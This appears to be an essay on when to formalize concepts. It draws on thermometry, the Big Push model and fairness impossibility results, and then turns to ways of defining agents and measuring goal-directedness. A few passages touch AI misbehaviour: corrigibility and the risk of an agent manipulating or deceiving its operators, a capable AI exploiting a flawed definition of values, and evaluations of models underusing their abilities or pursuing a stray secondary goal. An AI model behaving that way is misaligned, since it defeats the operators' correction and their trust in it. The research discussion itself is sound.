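In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without the assumption, by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much better. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature based on the theory of heat engines, and physicists could then correct their air thermometers against it.

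Thermometer readings had already been useful by then. For instance, a thermometer in melting ice stays at the same mark while the ice absorbs heat, which helped Joseph Black distinguish heat from temperature in the 1760s. Thermometers left out part of what people meant by "cold", since a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. But little was lost, because physicists could explain this difference by how quickly metal carries heat away from the hand.

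Both sides of the alignment dispute could cite this case in support. The first temperature scales were premature, because nobody knew what they measured, but they did little harm because scientists kept revising them. However, before anyone added numbers, people could already rank many things from cold to hot, and they agreed about most of them.

### An economic idea that nobody could model

In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that his field abandoned a good idea for a generation because economists couldn't express it in their models. He compares this to the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps used travelers' reports to fill in the interior, showing Timbuktu and the River Niger but also people with mouths in their stomachs. As mapmaking improved, cartographers stopped accepting second-hand reports. By the eighteenth century,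 maps had an accurate coastline but an almost empty interior, having lost real cities and rivers along with the monsters. Explorers eventually filled the interior in again, far more accurately.

The lost economic idea was that modernizing one industry may be profitable only if others modernize too. In 1943, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined a country that moves 20,000 unemployed workers into a new shoe factory. If it's the only new factory, it will probably lose money, because its workers can't buy all the shoes. If many industries start at once, their workers buy each other's products, and all of them may be profitable. A country can therefore stay poor because no single firm has a reason to go first. This idea was known as the Big Push, and it and related ideas influenced economists and governments for about 15 years.

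Krugman gives a simple model of it, based on one that Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published in 1989. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each industry has 10 workers, who each make one unit by traditional methods, and that each unit sells for 1. A modern factory needs 2 workers before it can make anything, plus half a worker for each unit, and must pay workers a wage of 1.5 to attract them.

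If one industry modernizes alone, it can sell only 10 units. It needs $2 + 5 = 7$ workers, who cost 10.5, so it loses 0.5. If every industry modernizes, each uses all 10 of its workers and makes $(10-2)/0.5 = 16$ units. The workers cost 15, so each factory earns 1, and the country's wages and profits are just enough to buy everything produced. The trap exists only because large-scale production is cheaper per unit. Without the 2 initial workers, a lone factory would need only 5, who would cost 7.5, and it would modernize without waiting for the others.

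A firm with economies of scale can be big enough to influence prices, and until about 1975 economists knew how to model a whole economy only if no firm had that power. In the 1940s an economist could still publish a persuasive verbal argument. By 1970, Krugman thinks, reviewers would have rejected an argument like Rosenstein-Rodan's because nobody knew how to model it. When Krugman was a student in the 1970s, these ideas had come to seem "not so much wrong as meaningless". Meanwhile, Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labor led to a huge number of papers. The evidence for it was weak, but economists could model it because it left out economies of scale.

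Krugman still defends economists' insistence on mathematics. Some of the best development economists, above all Albert Hirschman, stopped trying to build formal models and came to see this as a virtue. Krugman admires Hirschman's book but considers his strategy a dead end. He argues that people who claim to do without models are using metaphors, which are also simplified models, but they don't notice the simplifications. A formal model also shows what a conclusion depends on. In the example above, the trap depends on the wage, although verbal accounts had made it sound inevitable. At a wage of 1.4 a factory could modernize alone, and at 1.7 even a joint effort would lose money.

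Krugman also argues that ideas don't last unless someone puts them in a form that others can reproduce and teach. This seems partly to describe how economists behave, and it would be a poor reason for another field to copy them. Krugman also had a stake in the argument, since he had helped to bring economies of scale into trade theory. The 1989 model takes three pages, two equations and a diagram, and he wonders whether someone could have written it in 1955. But he says it is hard to know whether better theory would have led to better policy.

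The damage in this case came from treating whatever the mathematics of the time couldn't express as not worth discussing, not from a bad definition of development. Demanding an exact definition of "agent" before any discussion could do the same kind of harm, even if every definition researchers eventually accept is a good one.

### Definitions of fairness that can't all hold

Philosophers and lawyers argued about fairness long before computer scientists wrote formulas for it. The best-known dispute about these formulas concerns COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because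 about the same share of those who received it in each group went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that both could be right. Suppose a program has the same precision, 0.8, and the same miss rate, 0.2, in each of two groups. This means that 80% of the people it rates as high-risk reoffend, and that it rates 20% of those who reoffend as low-risk. The groups differ only in the share of people who reoffend.

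| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk rating | 400 | 160 |
| Don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Someone in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. For a base rate $p$, the general rule is

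$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times(1-\text{miss rate})$$

If the precision and miss rate are the same in both groups but $p$ is different, the false positive rates must differ too, except in trivial cases such as a program that makes no false accusations. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and miss rates, this difference alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widens the gap.

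Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They started with three conditions that sound like versions of the same idea. The first, calibration, means that in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score $x$ in both groups. The third is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score $y$ in both groups.

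The core of the proof is short. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, so

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\,(1-x) = (1-p)\,y$$

If the predictions are imperfect, $x$ is below 1, and we can divide to get $y/(1-x) = p/(1-p)$. The left side is the same for both groups, so $p$ must be the same too. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. The result applies to human judges as well as programs.

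This is a substantial gain from formalization. People who used the word "fair" had been asking for several things at once, and it's hard to see how they would have discovered in ordinary language that these things conflict. Something similar happened to "confirms" in Carnap's theory, except that separating the meanings of "fair" did not settle which one a court should use.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that formulas for fairness leave out central parts of the concept, a mistake they call the "formalism trap". Fairness depends partly on procedure. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Fairness also depends on context, and people in a democracy are entitled to keep disputing and changing what it requires.

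One of their examples is a guideline in American employment law. If a company hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, women's hiring rate is 70% of men's. This is below the guideline's threshold of 80%, so it counts as evidence of discrimination. The company can then respond that its hiring test is related to the job, and the applicants can respond that it refused to use an equally good test that was less discriminatory. Computer scientists turned the 80% threshold into a measure of bias and left out the rest of the legal argument.

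Selbst and colleagues worried that designers would come to assume a system is fair whenever it has a mathematical model of fairness built in. They borrowed a term from sociology, "closure by redefinition of the problem", for cases where people change the question to fit a solution they already have. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a hypothetical company telling a judge that it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. The proof might be correct for one of the standard definitions of fairness while the algorithm violates the others.

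Researchers discovered these limits fairly quickly. In 2011, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published an influential formal definition of fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment. The impossibility results followed within about six years, and the formalism trap two years after that. Yet researchers have kept using the formulas despite knowing their problems. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), the most widely recognized definitions are still statistical, such as equal error rates or equal selection rates. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) repeats the complaint that these measures cause a "narrowing of vision" (a phrase Krugman also used about models), but still evaluates systems with them.

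Some of this looks like lock-in, since people who see the frame's faults still work inside it. The measures may also be useful for limited purposes, and recent work does handle them with more care. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports several measures together because a single one can hide the trade-offs. It also cites a warning from Sariola and colleagues, who adjusted hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. Traditional measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies, which typically compare how employers treat matched applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) calls the choice among criteria a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out a difficulty with Dwork's definition, which is that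 someone has to decide which people count as similar.

The definitions fit large language models even less well. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that the formal frameworks either don't apply to general-purpose models or aren't feasible for them. One framework requires the program not to see sensitive facts such as nationality. This is easy if nationality is a column in a table. But if a sentence says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she comes from Portugal, removing her nationality removes the explanation. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in particular settings, with the people affected taking part, and setting standards for developers' responsibilities.

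### What the better outcomes had in common

We can't infer from these four cases how often early formalization succeeds, because they weren't chosen at random. They are well known partly because each makes a good story, and people have forgotten many formulas that led nowhere. But the cases do suggest that timing matters less than one might expect. Thermometers had numerical scales about 150 years before Kelvin's definition of temperature, and physics benefited. Economists took 46 years to produce the model of the Big Push, and the delay did harm. People had discussed fairness informally for centuries before anyone formalized it, and the first formulas still left out a great deal.

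Whether a field formalized early or late seems to have mattered less than whether people kept using what the mathematics left out. Scientists kept comparing thermometers with touch and with other thermometers, while economists stopped reading arguments that had no model. Post's advice to treat a definition as a hypothesis fits this pattern. So does Landsman's argument in *Rigour from rules* that even in mathematical physics, definitions begin in experience, harden into rules and are best seen as hypothetical.

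The successful cases also had some check that didn't depend on the definition itself. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. A function that people could calculate but a Turing machine could not would have refuted Turing's definition. Definitions of fairness are checked against people's judgments about cases, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what is fair.

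The concept of an agent shares some of these features. People agree about many cases, such as a human or a rock, but not about a language model. In an online conversation, Alex and Elizabeth discuss whether agent foundations could settle its central concept as Turing settled computability, by publishing a framework that readers recognize as right. Gödel's rejection of Church's first proposal suggests that experts don't always give this recognition readily. Separate attempts to formalize agents and their objectives haven't converged as the definitions of computability did. For example, there are five ways of stating an objective in reinforcement learning that each express something the other four can't.

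Human values look more like fairness than temperature. People dispute them, change them and care about reasons and procedures as well as outcomes. A formal definition of fairness or values can also be gamed, which isn't a problem for temperature. A company can adjust its software to pass a fairness test, and a capable AI could exploit a faulty definition of values.

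## How would one find a roughly right account of agents first?

People could recognize a mechanical method of calculation and tell hot from cold long before anyone defined computability or temperature. Researchers who want a roughly right account of agents first are trying to reach a similar position, where they agree about many cases and know which features a definition has to keep. Some of their methods use mathematics along the way.

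### Formalizing for one use at a time

John Wentworth described one such method in a discussion of Adam Shimi's warnings about formulas. A researcher picks one use of a concept and formalizes the concept for that use only. She repeats this for other uses, then tries to unify the results. Wentworth generally expects this to take at least three uses, and he compares the process to triangulating a point on a map.

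The comparison helps explain the number of uses. A lost hiker who sees a church can draw a line through it on her map, and she must be somewhere on that line. A second landmark gives a second line, and the two will almost always cross, even if she has mistaken one church for another. A third line can reveal the mistake by missing the crossing. But landmarks in nearly the same direction are little help. When a reader asked how to choose the uses, Wentworth said he looks for ones that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon.

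Suppose the concept is "goal", and the first use is predicting where the bacterium *E. coli* will swim. It swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of a food chemical is rising. For this use, the goal can be a single quantity, the concentration at the bacterium's receptors, which its movements tend to increase. The bacterium doesn't have to represent food internally, and it also swims toward some chemicals it can't eat.

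The second use is predicting how a company will respond to a tax. Formal models usually treat the company's goal as profit. Suppose a product costs 95 to make, and the company can sell 10 units at 100 or 20 units at 90. The higher price brings in 1,000 and a profit of 50, while the lower brings in 1,800 and a loss of 100. A sales department that earns commission on revenue will prefer the lower price, so the company's goal can differ from the goals of its parts.

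For the third use, an engineer wants to know what a language-model agent (a language model that can take actions with tools) will do in a situation its instructions don't cover. The goal is given as text and changes from task to task, so the formal version needs the instruction as an input. Training may also have given the model tendencies that aren't in any instruction.

These versions have little in common as mathematics, but in all of them the system keeps reaching a similar outcome by different means. The bacterium changes course when the food moves, the company finds another supplier when one raises its prices, and the model tries another approach when a file is missing. One could describe a goal as an outcome that a system keeps bringing about despite obstacles. Someone who had studied only companies might have assumed that a goal lasts for years, and someone who had studied only language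 models might have assumed that it has to be stated.

This is still only a candidate. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) lists examples that a theory of agents and optimization should clarify, including humans and evolution, but also a ball rolling down a hill and a bottle cap that keeps water from spilling. The ball reaches the bottom from many starting points and bounces off rocks on the way, so the description above seems to give it a goal. A researcher who notices this problem before proving any theorems about the description could add a condition, for example that the system must sometimes move away from the outcome to reach it, or say that goals come in degrees.

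Triangulation depends on judging that the uses involve one phenomenon. If "goal" has two senses, as "confirms" did, trying to unify them should fail, and the failure would be informative. But a researcher can unify almost anything by making the account vague enough, so she also has to check what the account rules out.

### Preparing many concepts together

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that people can revise one concept without also revising related ones. He calls his alternative a hermeneutic net, after hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. A researcher does some preliminary work on every relevant concept, collecting examples, intuitions, existing formal versions and sentences in which the concept has to work, and noting where these conflict. She moves on once she can use the concept to work on related ones, even if she doesn't fully understand it. For example, after preparing "action",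 she can use the sentence "a decision is when an agent selects an action" when she gets to "decision".

One pass on "corrigibility" might start from the idea that a corrigible AI believes it is flawed, even in how it corrects its flaws. The entries below illustrate such a pass and are not Benson-Tilsen's own.

| Concept | Cases to collect | A formal version | What corrigibility demands of it |
|---|---|---|---|
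| Flaw | a wrong map; a bad habit of checking maps | error in an estimate | covers faults in the agent's ways of finding faults |
| Deceive | a false report; a true report chosen to mislead | lowering the accuracy of someone's beliefs | covers misleading an operator who reads the agent's internals |
| Operator | an engineer; a thief with her password | whoever controls an input channel | doesn't include the thief |

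The researcher then returns to "corrigibility" and finds that two demands on it conflict. The agent should report its flaws, but under utility indifference it also shouldn't care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. If a robot reports that its camera is failing, its operator becomes more likely to press the button, and an agent that doesn't care about the button has no reason of its own to make the report. She needs an account of influence that encourages honest warnings without encouraging manipulation. The entry for "deceive" helps, because it already includes true reports that mislead. After revising that entry, she has to look at "corrigibility" again, and the process repeats.

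This pass required no theorems, although the formula for utility indifference made the conflict easier to see. It also produced a requirement for testing later definitions.

Benson-Tilsen warns that in his own method, asking what a word means can turn into denying that it means anything. A critic can then reject every explanation of "deceive" by objecting to the ordinary words in it, and the researcher never gets to use the concept. He also warns that new ideas may share the errors of the old ones. If someone invents twenty definitions of "operator" that all assume the operator is whoever holds the button, testing twenty is hardly better than testing one. Generating ideas therefore helps only if people are also good at noticing what is wrong with them. And because an agent may change itself, he expects any concept that describes it to remain provisional.

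These are serious problems for an untested method. Triangulation at least produces a formula for each use, which others can check. The net suits concepts like corrigibility, where a formula for one use may leave out most of what people wanted.

### Agents made of other agents

A roughly right account also has to include the right kinds of things. The usual formal models describe one agent facing a world, but Kulveit (2024) points out in *Hierarchical Agency* that agents often consist of other agents, as companies consist of departments and states of citizens. His research group works on the mathematics of complex systems composed of humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*).

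Kulveit has no satisfactory account of when a group becomes an agent. As a working test, he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting something's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This often works for a company and for its employees, so both count as agents. A crowd in a shopping mall is probably easier to predict person by person.

An old puzzle about voting shows why theories of a single agent may not carry over to groups. Three managers have to choose between plans A, B and C. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA, and the third CAB. Each manager's preferences are consistent, but two managers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the company decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them, even though one could represent each manager's preferences.

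Kulveit wants a theory that uses the same type of mathematical object at every level. A model in which agents vote and produce a "contract" fails this test, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also be able to describe conflicts between levels, such as a group that gains agency at its members' expense, and its objects should represent something like beliefs and goals. He thinks Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are better suited to representing actions. He is more hopeful about active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience that tries to express everything, including goals, roughly as beliefs.

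Kulveit compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory. People knew a lot about cooperation and conflict, but the knowledge was scattered through books on military strategy, gambling and ethics, and he suspects that most people didn't see it as a subject for mathematics. He is looking for a roughly right account because he wants a formal theory. Before choosing a theory, he has listed what it must keep, much as Carnap recommended.

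Kulveit's main example from AI safety is a system with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. If the system helps prepare data for its own further training, the way these parts resolve their conflicts could affect what it becomes. He wants a theory that can express whether the whole treats its parts fairly, or even kindly. *a phylogeny of agents* has a related example, a company run entirely by AI systems. People could describe the company as a market or as a single utility maximizer, and it might be aligned under one description but misaligned under the other.

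A critic replied that it isn't useful to model a human mind as several agents, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Kulveit's test could help settle this if someone compared how well each description predicts what a person or an AI system does. Few people are available to try, as Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* puts the broader area that includes this idea at 5 to 10 full-time researchers.

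### Is the existing theory already close enough?

Researchers need less of this preparation if they already have a roughly right account of agents. Cole Wyeth, who wrote *We are confused about agency* and also analyzed joint AIXI with Hutter, agrees that people are confused about particular things, such as how one system could reliably allow another to correct it. But he thinks, with about 65% confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word for people's understanding of agency in general.

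Wyeth's main opponent in the discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, came to see that his own argument relied on there being a clean theory of bounded agents, meaning agents with limited memory and computing power. Wyeth doesn't expect such a theory, and this is their central disagreement. One might be hard to find because a bounded agent has to decide how long to compare plans, whereas an ideal agent compares them all and picks the best. Working out the best time to stop also takes time, and so does deciding how much time to spend on that. Perhaps a single principle covers all these decisions, or perhaps different agents just use different shortcuts.

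Wyeth compares agency to biological life. Life has some general principles, such as evolution, and thermodynamics limits what any organism can do, but organisms use many different mechanisms. Benson-Tilsen accepts the comparison but argues that someone who has never heard of evolution, or of the networks in which genes switch each other on and off, lacks basic concepts for understanding life. Biologists in 1900 knew nothing of these networks, and he guesses that biologists in 2026 are missing other things.

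This led Wyeth to ask whether, by the standard he now applies to agency, he would have mistaken Lamarck's explanation of how species adapt for a mature theory. He suggested that he could have made this mistake only for a short period, because Lamarck and Darwin were contemporaries, though he said he didn't know the history well. But Lamarck published his main account in 1809, the year Darwin was born, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. The comparison is less comforting than Wyeth thought, because for fifty years a biologist could have known a theory that was partly on the right track without knowing about natural selection.

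Darwin's theory is perhaps the best example of a successful ballpark account. He stated natural selection in words, and biologists gave it a mathematical form mainly in the 1920s and 1930s. But in 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had already used arithmetic to expose a gap in it. He pointed out that if offspring blend their parents' traits, as many people believed, a rare advantage would soon disappear. If it halves in each generation, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten. A rare advantage can survive because inheritance works in discrete units, which the verbal theory had not included.

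Wyeth and his critics also disagree about how much understanding alignment needs. Wyeth thinks researchers who want to understand trust should study trust, and that trying to understand the nature of minds in general is a strategic mistake. Benson-Tilsen replies that a mind may change itself, so predicting which of its features will last requires a deeper understanding of minds. Wyeth compares AI safety to the moon landing, an engineering problem with some science in it. One critic put the field at about the stage rocketry had reached in 1903, when Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation, and concluded that the two disagreed about priors.

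Specific cases may be a better way to judge whether people have a roughly right account of agents. One participant listed about twenty things, from a thermostat to AIXI, and asked which were agents. Another, who regards agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan to hit narrow targets, answered yes for a steered rocket, a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon, and no for evolution. They considered the United Kingdom an agent only sometimes, and thought it was almost never useful to view humanity over the last thousand years as one. Many people would give similar answers, but the description of the cluster doesn't explain why Amazon should differ from the United Kingdom, as a good account would.

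Agreement about cases is only one sign that a concept is roughly right. The concept should also give consistent results when people use it for different purposes, have stable relations to neighboring concepts, and help predict what existing systems do. Researchers who try to measure goal-directedness can check for all of these.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott and colleagues based their measure on Dennett's intentional stance. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right. It moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The researchers ask how much better one can predict its moves by assuming that it is trying, imperfectly, to get the cheese than by guessing at random. The score is the difference in the average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse does:

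$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and so does one that always moves away from it, because both behaviors are equally unlikely to be accidental. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utility of cheese by ten doesn't change these scores, so the measure avoids the kind of fault that Wentworth found in Shimi's formula.

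Suppose an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent must then score at least as high on the measure for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Researchers therefore don't have to wait indefinitely for evidence of long-term aims. But in such a case the measure doesn't show whether the agent wants tomorrow's state for its own sake.

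An experiment in a small simulated world called CliffWorld showed a further problem. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured an agent that played optimally. Its score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when they instead searched possible goals for the one that best fit the agent's behavior. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to be aiming only for those.

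The choice of variables matters even more. If the goal can be about the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, as in Rohin Shah's example of the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would reveal little.

A few months later, Tom Everitt, who had worked on this measure, joined a different group of researchers in defining the concept another way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier measures mixed up having a goal with being good at reaching it. They compare a system with what it could do if it used all its relevant abilities:

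$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance with its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

Two hypothetical mice each reach the cheese 80% of the time. One has a poor nose, which points the right way 80% of the time, and always follows it. The other has a perfect nose but goes the wrong way 20% of the time. A mouse moving at random would succeed half the time.

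| | Prediction score | Share of ability used |
|---|---|---|
| Poor nose, always follows it | 0.19 | (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1 |
| Perfect nose, sometimes ignores it | 0.19 | (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 |

The scores in the first column also depend on the model's input, which here is only the cheese's location. If the model uses what each mouse smells instead, the first mouse becomes perfectly predictable and its score rises to 0.69, while the second mouse's score stays at 0.19. So two sensible definitions can disagree about the same behavior, and a single definition can give different results depending on how someone applies it. This is less worrying than it sounds because the definitions serve different purposes. One helps an observer decide whether a goal explains what a system does, and the other shows whether the system is holding back.

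To test language models, Everitt and colleagues had them build towers from three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. If two blocks are 8 and 7.5 centimeters high, someone who measures each once will pick the shorter one about 32% of the time. With 16 measurements of each, that falls to about 3%. The researchers first had each model estimate one block's height as a separate task. They recorded its errors and simulated how tall a tower it could build if it always measured that carefully.

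They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most of the models didn't use their full abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was just one step in a larger task. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and may have been close to fully goal-directed.

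A model's score was fairly consistent from task to task and agreed with other measures, such as whether the model would start again after its tower fell. This is the most important result for the definition. Thermometers of the same kind similarly agreed before anyone had a theory of temperature, and the agreement here suggests that the definition picks out something real about the models. But a low score could also mean that a model is bad at combining skills, which is arguably an ability in its own right. The models are also old by now, and building a tower of five blocks is very different from the goals that worry alignment researchers.

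More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through simulated grids to a goal square in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. It made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so its behavior seems to have depended on the task rather than incidental features of the layout. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time.

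The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. These moves are errors if the model's only goal is to reach the square, but the results also fit a model with a second, weaker goal of collecting keys. The difference would matter if the same model later found keys to something important.

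Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid that included the model's own position and the goal's location. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This helps distinguish a model that lacks information about where the goal is from one that has it but isn't heading there. However, a system can represent where something is without wanting to reach it.

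Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their examples don't seem to be a problem for such measures. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a score of 0 seems right because random movement is as good as any other. Their argument about how specifically to describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behavior may fit all three. CliffWorld has the same ambiguity, since an agent that wants any goal square can act the same as one that wants only the nearest squares.

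Rajcic and Søgaard also observe that real agents respond to each other. If one mouse runs away from the cheese, a rival has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become impractical. They doubt that examining an agent's internals will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and programs that examined the raw weights identified each network's task no better than chance. This is weak evidence about other methods, because different sets of weights can carry out the same task, and Arghal and colleagues examine activity instead of weights.

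Rajcic and Søgaard view a score as a measure of how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would partly agree, since they describe their own score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Such a score can still be useful, as long as nobody treats it as a complete description of what a system wants.

The measurements suggest that researchers have a roughly right account of agents for simple tasks with a stated goal, where the scores are fairly consistent and the errors make sense. They have much less evidence for cases where nobody has told the system its goal, which matter most for safety. Still, the researchers seemed able to revise their ideas, because Everitt helped publish a definition that takes ability into account only a few months after one that ignored it.

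### Deciding when the informal work is done

Even people who like these methods may worry that informal work can continue indefinitely. A reader of Altair's agenda asked how anyone would know if he was making progress. Altair declines to estimate when his research will succeed, but he expects to have enough for a coherent paper by the end of his third year and hopes for a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of the sixth. Another reader warned that pressure for quick results could push people toward easier questions, and noted that Einstein was puzzled by light at 16 but needed about ten more years to produce a theory.

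Formal work also has no rule for when to stop. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth asks why a theory of agents should include the rule for updating probabilities but not everything statisticians have built on it. But a proof doesn't have to be redone once it is finished, which was part of its appeal to Shimi.

A better rule would be to check whether the account is still changing. A researcher could write it down, ask people who had no part in it to supply new cases, and count how many require a revision. Ten cases in a row without a revision would be encouraging but not conclusive. If 26% of all such cases required one, the chance of seeing none in ten would be $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$, so by the usual statistical standard she can't rule out failure rates up to about that high. After thirty cases without a revision, that limit falls to about 10%.

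This calculation assumes that the new cases resemble those the account will eventually face, but future AI systems may not resemble anything on the list. The researcher should ask for cases from people who expect her to be wrong, and include the strangest existing systems she can find. She also needs a deadline, because developers won't wait for her list to stop changing. At the deadline, she can formalize the concept for the single use that matters most then, and label the result a draft.

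## Can researchers use mathematics without committing to one frame?

Even a draft definition meant for a single use gives people a frame, and the next use may need a different one. Some researchers would therefore use mathematics without tying it to one definition, instead of choosing between formalizing early and formalizing late.

### A thermostat in two frames

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of agency taken largely from philosophers and biologists. To be an agent, a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking for any of these four properties requires first making a choice that the system doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

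The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the easiest case. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program processes images with a neural network, we can treat the whole network as part of the agent, or only the last few layers, with the early ones as part of the world. Moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which policy is best.

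To say where an action comes from, we have to choose which causes to consider. A wall falls because an operator swings a wrecking ball into it, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a more exact test of agency, which is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a thermostat's "on" signal ran an air conditioner instead of a heater. If our model contains only the thermostat and the room, the thermostat would still switch on when the room got cold, so it fails the test. If the model also includes the factory, the thermostat arguably passes, because its makers would have designed it to switch on when the room got hot. Kenton and colleagues accept that their result depends on the choice of variables.

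Goals are even harder to identify. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" might have the goal of giving that output, much as Rohin Shah's robot might have the goal of twitching. In reinforcement learning, a reward of 0 for everything fits any behavior, because no action is better than any other. So we need another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

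A thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it. Two frames could both draw the boundary around the thermostat, treat it as the source of the switching and accept "keep the room near 20 degrees" as a goal, yet differ in what counts as adapting. In the first frame, any change of output in response to the temperature counts, so the thermostat adapts and is an agent. In the second, only a change in its rule counts, so the thermostat is not an agent, because its rule never changes.

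### Is agency relative, or is the definition unfinished?

A man who is 180 centimeters tall is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player. His height is the same in both comparisons, but "tall" is incomplete until someone names a comparison group. "Adaptive" seems to be incomplete in a similar way. Once we say which changes count, everyone who examines the thermostat should agree on whether it is adaptive, and people using either frame can agree that its output changes and its rule doesn't.

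Abel and colleagues go further: they call the choices arbitrary and expect any other definition of agency to depend on a frame too. They present this as a philosophical argument and say they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because a purpose often settles the choice. Suppose someone leaves a window open in winter and we want to know whether the thermostat will adapt. That depends on whether its rule can change, and the second frame rightly leads us to expect that it will just keep running the heater. Some boundaries, such as one around half the thermostat and an unrelated object, would serve no sensible purpose.

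Several researchers have completed the definition by adding a condition. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) says that behavior alone isn't enough, and that a thermostat merely reacts because it can't evaluate alternatives. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) is about systems that deliberate using a model of the world, but allows that other fields may need other concepts. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that if something is an agent whenever an observer can name a state it prefers, the concept no longer separates agents from other things. A flame and a cell can both keep themselves going, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. These conditions differ, so researchers can complete the definition with one of them without showing that everyone else should use the same one.

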